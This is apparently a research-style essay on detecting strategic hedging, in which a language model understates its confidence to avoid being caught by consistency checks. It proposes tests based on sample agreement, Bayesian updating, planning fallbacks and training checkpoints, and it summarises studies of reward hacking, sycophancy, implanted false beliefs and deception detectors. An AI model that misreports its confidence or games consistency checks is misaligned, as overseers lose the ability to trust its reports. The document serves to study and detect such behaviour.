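Suppose all 20 forced answers about the company are "default". The model may be sure of default, but a model that puts the chance at 60% should also answer "default" every time if the tester asks for its best guess. The entropy is zero in both cases. On yes-or-no questions, then, agreement shows which answer the model favors but may reveal little about how strongly. The tester also has to ask how likely the forced answer is to be right.

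The results also depend on the model's temperature setting, which controls how varied its output is. Lower temperatures make the most likely answer more common. If a model assigns "default" a probability of 70%, it will answer "default" about 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5, and always at 0.

Training can make an assistant's answers less varied without making them more accurate. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9.3 percentage points after training on people's preferences between answers, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the increase in the gap came from a uniform sharpening of the probabilities, which the researchers could undo by rescaling.

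The correction can be large. To match GPT-4o's confidence to its accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the logarithms of its probabilities by 4.1 before converting them back. If the same correction applied to a yes-or-no question, it would reduce a raw probability of 90%, which would typically produce 18 matching answers out of 20, to 63%. A tester who read those 18 matching answers as 90% confidence would wrongly conclude that an honest "it could go either way" seriously understated the model's confidence.

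A model can also repeat the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. Such answers have zero semantic entropy, just as a well-known fact does. The model may believe the answer, or it may doubt it but have no alternative that it generates as easily, in which case its hedge is honest.

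Scattered answers are ambiguous too. Gekhman and colleagues found in their study of hidden knowledge that a model may fail to produce a fact that its activations favour. Such a model is being honest when it says it doesn't know. A strategic hedger might also vary its forced answers deliberately to appear uncertain. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that semantic entropy is unreliable on its own, because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of its outputs. The count-based version doesn't use those probabilities directly, but its samples come from the same distribution.

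### Telling misreport from caution

Concentration is more informative when a tester knows how often concentrated answers are right. To find out, the tester could force answers to several hundred questions about whether particular companies defaulted, sort them by how many of the 20 samples agree, and calculate the accuracy of each group. The outcomes must be known but date from after the model's training data ends, or the model may remember them. The tester then asks for the model's confidence in each forced answer. The table shows how to interpret a hedge on a new question, using rough figures for a choice between two options.

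| Accuracy of similar forced answers | Agreement on this question | Stated confidence in the forced answer | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Low | 50% | Honest uncertainty |
| 50% | High | 50% | A repeated guess that the model honestly doubts |
| 60% | High | 60% | Caution, with a threshold above 60% |
| 90% | High | 90% | Caution, with a very high threshold |
| 90% | High | 50% | Misreport |

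Only the last row suggests that the model understates its confidence, and even there it may be unaware of how reliable its answers are. A model that is right 90% of the time may sincerely consider itself a poor forecaster. The evidence of misreporting is stronger if the model also acts on its answer, for example by accepting a four-to-one bet on default.

Misreporting could still be a habit, such as writing "50%" whenever a question concerns the future. To show that it is strategic, the tester would have to repeat the procedure with and without telling the model to expect a check, and find that the warning lowers the model's stated confidence but doesn't change its forced answers.

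## Does the professed uncertainty govern updating and later reasoning?

A model's probability estimate should affect its later reasoning as well as its reply. If a model really puts the chance that a borrower will default at 50%, strong evidence should move that estimate a long way in either direction, and any plan the model makes in the meantime should allow for both outcomes. A model that only professes 50% may barely respond to the evidence and may plan as if the outcome were settled. One side of this dispute treats these effects as the best evidence of what an uncertain reply means. The other side replies that language models update and plan so erratically that even sincere doubt may not have these effects.

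### Evidence against the suspected belief

In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a credit check clears 80% of the companies that go on to survive but only 4% of those that go on to default. If it clears a company, the likelihood ratio for default is 0.04/0.80, or 1/20, and a model should multiply its odds of default by that ratio. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of default starts with odds of 1, which fall to 0.05, a probability of about 5%. A model that professes 50% but believes 98% starts with odds of 49, which fall only to 2.45, or about 71%.

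| Real belief in default | After evidence 20 to 1 against default | After evidence 20 to 1 for default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 98% | 71% | 99.9% |

The two models end up 66 percentage points apart after contrary evidence but only 5 points apart after supporting evidence, a gap that rounding could hide. Stronger contrary evidence doesn't always separate them more. At 1,000 to 1 against default, they end at 0.1% and 5%. The gap is widest, at 75 points, when the evidence is 7 to 1 against default, because 7 is the square root of the suspected odds of 49 to 1.

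A single result can mislead if the model updates weakly. An honest model that ignored the credit check would stay at 50%, and working backwards with Bayes' rule would give it a prior belief of 95%. The tester can correct for this by presenting supporting evidence in one conversation and equally strong contrary evidence in another. If the model always moves its log-odds by a fraction *b* of the right amount, then

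log-odds after supporting evidence = log-odds before + *b* ln 20,

log-odds after contrary evidence = log-odds before − *b* ln 20,

and the average of the two is the log-odds before, whatever *b* is. With *b* = 0.5, an honest 50% would end at 82% and 18%, and a concealed 98% at 99.5% and 92%.

Both conversations should omit the model's earlier reply, because a model that can see it may simply put 0.5 into Bayes' rule. Even with the reply omitted, a model that deliberately updates from a pretended 50%, as the sceptical view imagines, would pass.

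### A hedge that decisive evidence doesn't move

If the model still gives a 50% chance of default after the contrary evidence and also after the supporting evidence, no single prior belief explains both answers. Under Bayes' rule, the first would imply a prior of 95% and the second a prior of 5%. It may be that the model treats the evidence as uninformative, which the tester can check by asking how often the credit check clears companies that survive and companies that default. If the model answers 80% and 4% but still puts the chance of default at 50%, its 50% isn't an estimate based on the evidence.

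A model that keeps hedging after decisive evidence is more likely to be doing so from habit than from strategy. If it hedges to avoid being caught in an error, it has less reason to hedge once an error is unlikely. Two independent results, each favouring an answer by 20 to 1, would move an honest estimate of 50% to odds of 400 to 1. A payoff-maximising model would then hedge only if the penalty for a caught error were more than 400 times the reward for a correct answer. A habit of answering questions about the future with "it could go either way" needn't respond to evidence at all. The exception is a model that hedges because a topic is controversial, since a definite answer may stay risky however well supported it is.

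An instruction can also stop a model from updating a probability. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models what probability to assume for a coin landing heads, then showed them new tosses. No model whose answers they could interpret revised the instructed figure when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but four of the six models asked for the probability of heads on the next toss did revise it. A system prompt that demands neutrality could presumably also keep a model at 50% despite new evidence, but only when the question is asked in certain ways.

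### How well models update

The evidence test works only if models update reasonably well when they are not hedging strategically. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. They measured how far each deviated from Bayesian updates, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which suggests that the probabilities going into the calculation were wrong. A departure from Bayes' rule can therefore be a sensible correction, so on its own it is poor evidence of strategic hedging.

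The direction of updates is more dependable. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday statements, each followed by a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 configurations of models and settings, the stated probability moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The data didn't show how large the movements should have been. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated patients' risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Stronger evidence produced larger revisions in 99.93% of the cases where the patient was getting worse and 97.58% of those where the patient was improving. The revisions differed in size between the two directions.

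That asymmetry can distort the averaging method. If an honest model at 50% gave bad news full weight and good news half weight, it would end at 95% and 18%, and a tester who averaged the log-odds would infer a prior belief of 68%. The tester should therefore run the same pair of results on companies about which the model has no apparent reason to hedge, and compare the two groups.

The size of models' updates is less reliable than their direction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and asked for the probability of a biological hypothesis after each. They compared each update, measured as a change in log-odds, with the change in the actual odds that the hypothesis was true. The models' updates were larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6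 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well (AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737), but the squared error of their probabilities was no better than that of always answering 50%. Their estimates were generally too low, which is different from hedging towards the middle.

Overreaction to evidence can make a concealed belief look like honest doubt. A model that doubled every update would drop from a concealed 98% to 11% after the credit check. Supporting evidence would push it above 99.99%, but if it reported this as 99%, the average would suggest a prior belief of only 78%. In a more extreme example from *AutoDiscovery (2025)*, a model had a strong prior belief in a hypothesis, but its stated probability fell to 0.51 once experimental evidence was in the prompt. Combining the prior and the evidence with Bayes' rule gave 0.74. The paper concludes that the evidence had completely displaced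 the prior. If a model treats its concealed beliefs the same way, the test can't find them.

The wording of the evidence also changes its effect. Li and colleagues measured how many new tosses an existing belief was worth. For an ideal observer, a belief based on 64 tosses is worth 64, whether the prompt lists every toss or only gives the totals. Across nine open models, it was worth 20 to 53 when the tosses were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarised, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. This may be compatible with *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which found that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule (a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size). That study measured consistency as the correlation between observed and expected updates, which stays the same if every update is twice as large as it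 should be.

An honest 50% may also rest on a little evidence or a lot, which affects how far new evidence should move it. For an observer who starts with no view about a coin, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. One more head raises the estimate to 60% in the first case and 51% in the second. A tester who adds another year of accounts may therefore see little movement from an honest model that has already studied ten years. The tester can avoid this problem by using evidence with a stated error rate for the claim itself, provided it is independent of what the model already knows.

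Models update more accurately when they reason. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, while modern reasoning models calculated exact answers in problems with a known solution. Among Li and colleagues' open models, three that wrote out the totals before answering gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Their answers followed the written totals even when they had miscounted, which is a good reason to keep the professed 50% out of the conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, belief updates read from a model's internal states were much closer to Bayesian than its stated updates, but updating deteriorated as the games went on.

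Some evidence supports inferring a model's earlier belief from its updates. In Gupta, Corona and colleagues' *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, models broadly followed Bayes' rule and deviated mainly because their starting beliefs were poorly calibrated. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models' final estimates were close to those implied by their own earlier answers, though the order of the questions mattered a great deal.

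### Weighing evidence or deferring to it

A model may also update because it accepts whatever it is told. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) added claims to multiple-choice questions and varied who made them. When a user suggested a different answer, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 98% and 27%. A model that adopts suggestions as often as Sonnet 5 might therefore abandon a concealed belief and appear honestly unsure, and one that adopts them as rarely as Opus 5 might hardly move from 50% even if its uncertainty is honest.

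Telling the model that the user won't see its answer probably won't remove this deference. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would read the reply, the user's false claim had about as much influence as before.

Presenting a result with its error rates is better than presenting somebody's conclusion, because the tester can then vary the rates while keeping the wording the same.

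| Evidence against default | From an honest 50% | From a concealed 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (uninformative) | 50% | 98% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 96% |
| 7 to 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 71% |

A model that updates as much after the uninformative check as after the 20-to-1 check is deferring to the wording. Updating in proportion to the evidence is more encouraging but not decisive, because Shapira and colleagues found that models also deferred more to sources with a better stated record. A model that adopted the odds suggested by the check would match the honest column exactly, whatever it had believed before.

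The tester can find out by repeating the test on a company whose chance of default the model openly puts at 98%. If its estimate falls to about 71% after the 20-to-1 check, the model is using its prior beliefs when it updates, and a fall from a professed 50% to 5% then supports honest uncertainty. If the estimate falls from 98% to 5%, the test can't show whether this model is concealing a belief.

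### Plans that work only if the claim is true

The other test is to check what a model does after it has hedged. Suppose it says that it can't tell whether the company will default. In a new conversation, a manufacturer that buys parts from the company asks the same model for a two-year purchasing plan. The plan cancels the contract, pays for tooling at another supplier, and sells the spare parts that fit only the old design. It makes no provision for the company surviving, although the manufacturer would then have spent the money for nothing. The model could also build the assumption of default into a program, such as a cash-flow forecast that writes off every payment from the company after the first year and has no setting to change this.

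A judge who hasn't seen the model's stated probability can score each step that depends on the company's future. A step scores +1 if it works only if the company defaults and −1 if it works only if the company survives. It scores 0 if it works either way, or if the plan states the assumption and gives a fallback in case it is wrong. The plan's score is the average over these steps, so four steps at +1 and one at 0 give 0.8.

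The tester then asks for 20 plans in separate conversations and calculates two averages. The average of the absolute values shows how far the plans commit to one outcome, and the average of the signed values shows whether they favour the same outcome each time.

| Pattern across 20 plans | Average ignoring signs | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Plans allow for both outcomes | Near 0 | Near 0 |
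| Each plan assumes one outcome, chosen more or less at random | High | Near 0 |
| Every plan assumes default | High | High |

Only the last pattern suggests that the model leans towards a default. The middle pattern may just mean that the model has difficulty keeping several possibilities open. In a clinical study reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), models were often much better at giving a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of uncertain ones.

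A model may also plan consistently for a supplier's default out of caution, since a careful buyer prepares for default even when it is unlikely. Stating the costs in the prompt may not fix this. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. A better control is a second task in which caution favors the opposite assumption. For example, a rival might ask whether to build a factory to serve the supplier's customers, where the cautious assumption is that the supplier will survive. A model that plans for default in both tasks is more likely to believe that the supplier will default.

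### How deeply a model holds a belief

Researchers can use implanted facts to study whether a model's beliefs carry over into later reasoning, because they know what they tried to make the model believe. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers used persuasive system prompts, direct edits to the network, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true.

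They then looked for the fact's effects in tasks that didn't ask about it. The model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimated the cost of maintaining bakery equipment. Prompting and fine-tuning generally led it to use the false fact in these tasks, but direct edits mostly did not. Even with prompting and fine-tuning, the most implausible facts often failed to carry over.

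The two successful methods, fine-tuning and prompting, gave different results under challenge. When Slocum and colleagues warned the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the fine-tuned models mostly kept the belief, while the prompted models often gave it up. The same thing happened when another model argued against the fact over four turns. A model can therefore use a claim in later steps while holding it only as a shallow assumption, and here challenging the models revealed the difference.

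Probes didn't separate them as well. A standard truth probe mostly classified the false facts as true after either prompting or fine-tuning, so a probe that classifies "default" as true could be detecting an assumption the model adopted for the task. A stricter probe, trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible fine-tuned ones. It relied partly on a feature associated with hypothetical scenarios. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may represent some implanted facts somewhat like hypotheticals, but caution that a difference in representation doesn't necessarily mean disbelief.

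Another check is to ask the model about neighbouring facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats consistently correct answers to such questions as evidence that a belief is structured. When the correct answers aren't known, a tester can still check which outcome the model's answers fit. If a model gives a 50% chance that a company will default but, in separate conversations, predicts that bondholders will recover a third of their money and that most of the staff will be looking for work, those predictions fit default. Several such answers are harder to dismiss than one plan, though they could all come from a single assumption about struggling companies.

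### Working assumptions and concealed beliefs

Planning on one outcome is often compatible with honest doubt. A model that gives a company a 60% chance of defaulting may have to choose a supplier today. If no plan works in both cases, it should choose the plan that works if the company defaults. At exactly 50%, either choice is reasonable. A programmer who doesn't know how a file is formatted will write code for the most common format without believing the file must use it.

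A better sign is whether the model pays for a cheap fallback. Suppose the purchasing plan would lose $1 million if the company survived, and an option to renew the old contract would prevent that loss for $100,000. At a professed 50%, the expected loss is $500,000, so the plan should include the option. A model that was 98% sure of default would expect to lose only $20,000 and would leave it out. In general, the fallback is worth buying when

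chance that the assumption is wrong > cost of the fallback / loss it prevents.

Leaving out the fallback therefore implies less than 10% doubt, if the model understands the costs and cares about them. The tester can vary the price to find where the model stops buying the fallback. The tester can also include some plans where the model openly states its confidence, to check that it normally buys fallbacks when it should.

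Asking a model which assumption its plan relies on is less useful. An honest model should name the assumption and be able to write an alternative plan, but so could a model that believed default would occur and had only been told to consider both outcomes.

The tester can combine the evidence test with planning. If the credit check clears the company, an honest model's estimate of default falls from 50% to 5%, and it should now plan for survival. A model that secretly believed default was 98% likely still puts it at 71%, so it may keep planning for default, although it now has good reason to pay for the $100,000 option. The tester should ask for the new plan in a fresh conversation, with the credit check in the prompt from the start. Slocum and colleagues found that a model rarely reverses a conclusion it reached early in its reasoning, so if the conversation continued, an assumption made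 for convenience in the first plan could look like a firm belief in the second.

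## Comparing hedging before and after consistency training

It is hard to tell from a finished model where its hedging came from, but developers usually keep checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of training, which they can compare. Suppose an assistant hedges on 10% of questions about company defaults before it is rewarded for giving consistent answers, and on 40% afterwards, although it knows as much about companies as before. On one view, the reward is the likely cause, because an answer that commits to nothing rarely conflicts with other answers. Critics reply that the earlier model may have been overconfident and that the training corrected this, which would mean the original 10% was too low.

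### What consistency training rewards

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define consistency training as any procedure that encourages a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples, without labelled target answers. In general form, it minimises the average of

*d*(*f*(*x*, *τ*₁), *f*(*x*, *τ*₂)),

where *f*(*x*, *τ*) is the model's output or internal state for prompt *x* under a variation *τ*, such as a paraphrase, and *d* is the distance between two outputs. A model that replied "it is hard to say" to every prompt would reduce this to zero, much as a model that always answers 0.5 passes many consistency checks.

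Consistency training could also increase honest uncertainty. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance that a company will default when the question uses the word "default", but 65% when it uses "fail to repay". If the model gives a definite answer only above 90%, it answers the first version and hedges on the second. Training it to treat the two versions alike might move both estimates to 80%, so that it hedges on both. The model would have learned nothing new about the company, but 80% may well be a better estimate than either of the original two.

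*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) provides some evidence for the critics' view. It trained guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text, to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. The models' expected calibration error fell by up to 40%, although the training didn't aim at calibration. But guard models only classify text, so this is weak evidence about when an assistant would hedge.

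### Effects on four known faults

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven methods on 108 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known fault. They made the organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Five of the methods produce new training answers. The model organism answers new prompts, a procedure selects, filters or revises the answers, and the researchers fine-tune the organism on the results. One method keeps whichever of three answers has the highest average token probability. Another has a separate model choose among answers produced in three different ways. A third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the answer the organism gives when reasoning step by step or writing in a structured format. In the fourth, the organism revises its own draft, and in the fifth, it grades its own answer.

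The remaining two methods use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an added cue that tends to trigger the fault. They train the organism to respond to the second prompt as it would to the first, by matching either its outputs or its activations.

The table shows how often each fault decreased across all seven methods and the average change in percentage points for the five methods that produce new answers. The last column shows the change from fine-tuning the organism on one of its own answers per prompt, without selecting or revising any.

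| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Five answer-producing methods | Unselected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −9.1 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 72% | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation (relying on a misleading cue) | 50% | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 25% | +4.2 | −0.7 |

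For the first two faults, fine-tuning on the organism's own unselected answers accounted for much of the effect. Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidate answers. With the self-grading method, reward hacking fell by 22.0% with one candidate but didn't fall with eight. The scores used for selection were mostly unrelated to whether an answer showed the fault. Africa and Mani conclude that relabelling, which replaces the training answers with ones the organism has generated, was probably the main cause of the changes, but they don't claim to have explained them fully.

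Sycophancy, by contrast, increased under four of the five answer-producing methods but hardly changed with unselected answers, so selection or revision probably contributed. The evidence for this is modest, since only one method showed a statistically significant difference in direct comparisons with unselected answers.

Africa and Mani didn't test hedging, but they suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that stay stable across prompts and weakens those that vary. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Stock hedges such as "it could go either way" look more like the sycophantic replies, so consistency training could plausibly make them more common. But the suggested pattern doesn't always hold, because reward hacking, despite this variety, increased in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

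The paired-prompt methods also depend on how the model responds to the clean prompt. They increased sycophancy here, whereas earlier work found they reduced it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their model organisms, which were often sycophantic even without the added cue. A developer could use the same method against strategic hedging by pairing a question with a version that warns of a consistency check. If the model hedges only after the warning, the training should make it commit in both cases. If it already hedges on the plain question, the training would reinforce the hedge.

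### When selection favours hedges

Proposition 3.2 in Africa and Mani's paper describes what happens when a developer draws *k* independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *η*(*s*) be the chance that an answer with score *s* has a given fault. If *η* never falls as *s* rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to have the fault as a single random answer, and increasing *k* can't lower that chance. If *η* never rises with *s*, the reverse holds. The proof works for any property that an answer either has or lacks, so it applies to hedging.

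Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are hedges, and hedges always score higher than commitments. The selected answer is then a hedge unless all *k* candidates are commitments, which gives

Pr(selected answer is a hedge) = 1 − 0.7^*k*.

If a model hedges in 30% of its answers and hedges always score higher than other answers, best-of-three selection will choose a hedge 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the time. For best-of-eight selection, the figure is 94%. If the model then learned to hedge 66% of the time and the developer repeated best-of-three selection, hedges would make up 96% of the second set of training answers. If hedges always scored lower, best-of-three selection would reduce them from 30% to about 3%.

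Real scores are unlikely to separate hedges from commitments so cleanly. With two candidates, if a hedge scores higher than a commitment 60% of the time, the share of hedges rises only from 30% to 34%.

Whether the scores favour hedges depends on the scoring method. Average token probability might favour stock hedges, because their wording is predictable. Agreement among samples favours the most common reply. Suppose a model answers "hard to say" 40% of the time, "default" 35% and "survival" 25%. A vote over many samples would select the hedge, even though the model gives a definite answer 60% of the time.

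Before training, a developer can sample answers, sort them by score and count the hedges at each score level. If higher-scoring answers contain more hedges, selection will increase hedging. If they don't, training could still change the hedging rate through relabelling.

### Rewards that changed how often models decline

Training can change how often a model hedges. *Honesty over Accuracy* introduced Reinforced Hesitation, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for an error. The paper used it to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different values of *λ*. With no penalty, the model almost never declined to answer and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it declined every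 puzzle.

The effect was weaker on competition maths, where the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased declines from almost none to 34%. Correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The more cautious model would have been right on about 75% of the problems it declined if it could still solve everything the other one solved. A penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence, so declining most of those problems was reasonable.

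Reinforced Hesitation bases its reward on whether answers are correct, so it isn't consistency training. It shows that a reward can change a model's threshold for answering, but not that a reward for consistency would do so.

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) used a reward for agreement. Two small assistants proposed tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves, then judged each task eight times. The reward was the share of the eight judgments that matched the majority. The assistants learned to raise this reward by proposing tasks that were too simple or too complex and by using keywords that made agreement easy. Kale and Dhami added filters to remove repetitive tasks, improbable text, and tasks that mentioned things like generating images.

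The filters address the choice of tasks but not models that give the same judgment every time. A model that called every task infeasible would always get the full reward of 1, while one that was honestly undecided and chose each label half the time would get 0.64 on average.

The critics can cite higher scores on an outside test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, but the gains could reflect better self-knowledge, a greater tendency to decline, or both. Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so if F1 measures how well a model identifies those, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7%.

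### A comparison across checkpoints

To find out whether consistency training increases hedging, a tester should ask the same questions of three versions of the model: the base model (pretrained on text but not yet trained as an assistant), the assistant just before consistency training, and the assistant just after. For each version, the tester measures how often it hedges, how accurate it is when it has to answer, and what probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its answers.

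Africa and Mani's results suggest adding a control, a copy of the assistant fine-tuned for just as long on its own unselected answers. If the control hedges as much as the consistency-trained assistant, relabelling is enough to explain the increase in hedging.

The tester should also use several checkpoints from the consistency training, because how often a model declines to answer can change a lot during training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300.

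The table compares the assistant before and after consistency training.

| Hedging | Forced accuracy | Token probability of forced answers | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | The training raised the threshold or taught the model to express less confidence |
| Rises | Unchanged | Falls towards accuracy | The training corrected overconfidence |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The model lost knowledge and is honestly less sure |
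| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign that the training affected hedging |

Only the first row supports the view that the reward encouraged hedging over honest reports, and that row also includes ordinary caution. To separate strategic hedging from ordinary caution, the tester again needs to ask for a probability as well as an answer.

Researchers often rescale token probabilities to match a model's accuracy, but rescaling each checkpoint separately would hide the correction that critics expect. If an assistant's forced answers are right 70% of the time both before and after training, and their average token probability falls from 95% to 70%, rescaling would make both averages 70%, so the tester should also report the raw probabilities.

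Models may lose knowledge during training. Africa and Mani's models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a general exam with four options per question, after training with the two paired-prompt methods, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. Guessing would give 25%. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by model implies an average of only about 33% for those five methods. If such a model hedges because it doesn't know the answer, a tester who measures only hedging could easily mistake this for strategic hedging.

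When correct answers are available, the tester can also check which questions the new hedges are on. Suppose the assistant gets 700 of 1,000 questions right when forced to answer, and after training it hedges on 300 more questions than before. If the new hedges are unrelated to whether it would be right, about 210 will be on questions it gets right and 90 on questions it gets wrong. If the training corrected overconfidence about particular questions, far more than 90 should be on questions it gets wrong.

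### Whether a base model is a fair reference

A base model continues text, so how often it hedges partly reflects how often people hedge in similar documents. It may answer "yes" to a question about default because the prompt looks like a quiz, and quizzes have definite answers. The assistant hedging more than the base model is therefore not evidence that it is hiding something.

Token probabilities seem a better basis for comparison. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration worsened with reinforcement learning, which made base models look more honest. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated until the researchers rescaled their probabilities with a single temperature setting.

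*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* adds newer evidence from four open models. Its main comparison starts after the first stage of assistant training and includes no base models. The table shows how often the models declined short-answer questions under a rule requiring 75% confidence, and how far their token probabilities exceeded their accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions. "Before" and "after" refer to training on people's preferences between answers.

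| Model | Declined, before | Declined, after | Excess confidence, before | Excess confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% | 70% | 18 points | 26 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 19 points | 25 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 3% | 10 points | 24 points |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% | 12% | 16 points | 25 points |

OLMo 3 declined far more questions after preference training, even though its token probabilities became more overconfident. These models hadn't gone through consistency training, but a tester who saw the same change after that stage might well suspect the consistency reward. The extra declines seem to have been useful. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −3 for an error, OLMo 3's average score improved from −0.79 to −0.28.

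Base models may also respond differently to consistency training itself. When Africa and Mani made their organisms from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average. With organisms made from the assistant version, the average change was −0.2 points.

The fairest way to judge what consistency training did is therefore to compare the final assistant with the assistant just before that training. The base model is more useful for checking whether the knowledge was present after pretraining. If the base model gives a high probability to the correct option on questions that the final assistant declines, the assistant may still have that knowledge, and requiring it to answer can test whether it does.

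### Why a rise caused by training need not be strategic

In the best-of-three example, the share of hedges rises from 30% to 66% because the selection procedure favors them. This increase doesn't require the model to detect the check or predict a benefit from hedging. Fine-tuning on the selected answers could teach the model to write "hard to say" more often, which would be habitual hedging.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives a clear example, although the training targets came from the model's own confidence and not from a consistency reward. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, training it to answer when its recalibrated confidence was above the threshold and to write "I don't know" otherwise. At a stated threshold of 75%, the fine-tuned model answered only 1% of questions. It declined about 94% of those that the original model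 had answered correctly with recalibrated confidence above 75%. When told never to decline, it was no less accurate than before, so the training hadn't removed its knowledge.

However, the declines don't look strategic. The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors, it answered 32% to 42% of questions, and it didn't answer fewer as the penalty increased. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to at least 93%. If the model were declining to avoid penalties, a request for brevity would not be expected to have such a large effect.

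To find out whether consistency training has taught a model to hedge strategically, the tester can run the earlier test, which varies the warning about a check, on the checkpoints from before and after training. The hedging rates in this table are invented.

| Model | No check signalled | Check signalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before consistency training | 10% | 12% |
| After, if it learned a habit | 40% | 42% |
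| After, if it learned to respond to the check | 15% | 45% |

After consistency training, the habitual model hedges 30 points more both with and without the warning. The other model hedges only 5 points more without the warning but 33 points more with it. If its forced answers and their token probabilities haven't changed, the gap between those two increases is much better evidence of strategic hedging than the overall rise.

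## Can a test for strategic hedging be checked against known cases?

When a test flags a hedge as strategic, the value of the flag depends on the test's recall (the share of strategic hedges it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of other hedges it flags by mistake). A tester can run many tests without knowing what caused any hedge, but measuring these two rates requires hedges whose causes are already known.

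Researchers disagree about whether anyone can yet assemble a collection of known cases of strategic hedging. Some use substitutes, such as models told or trained to hide what they know, or released models that censor certain topics. Others doubt that these substitutes are labeled correctly, and that error rates measured on them would hold for strategic hedging that nobody deliberately induced.

### Why known cases are scarce

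In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. The label depends on what a model believes and wants, which a transcript doesn't show directly.

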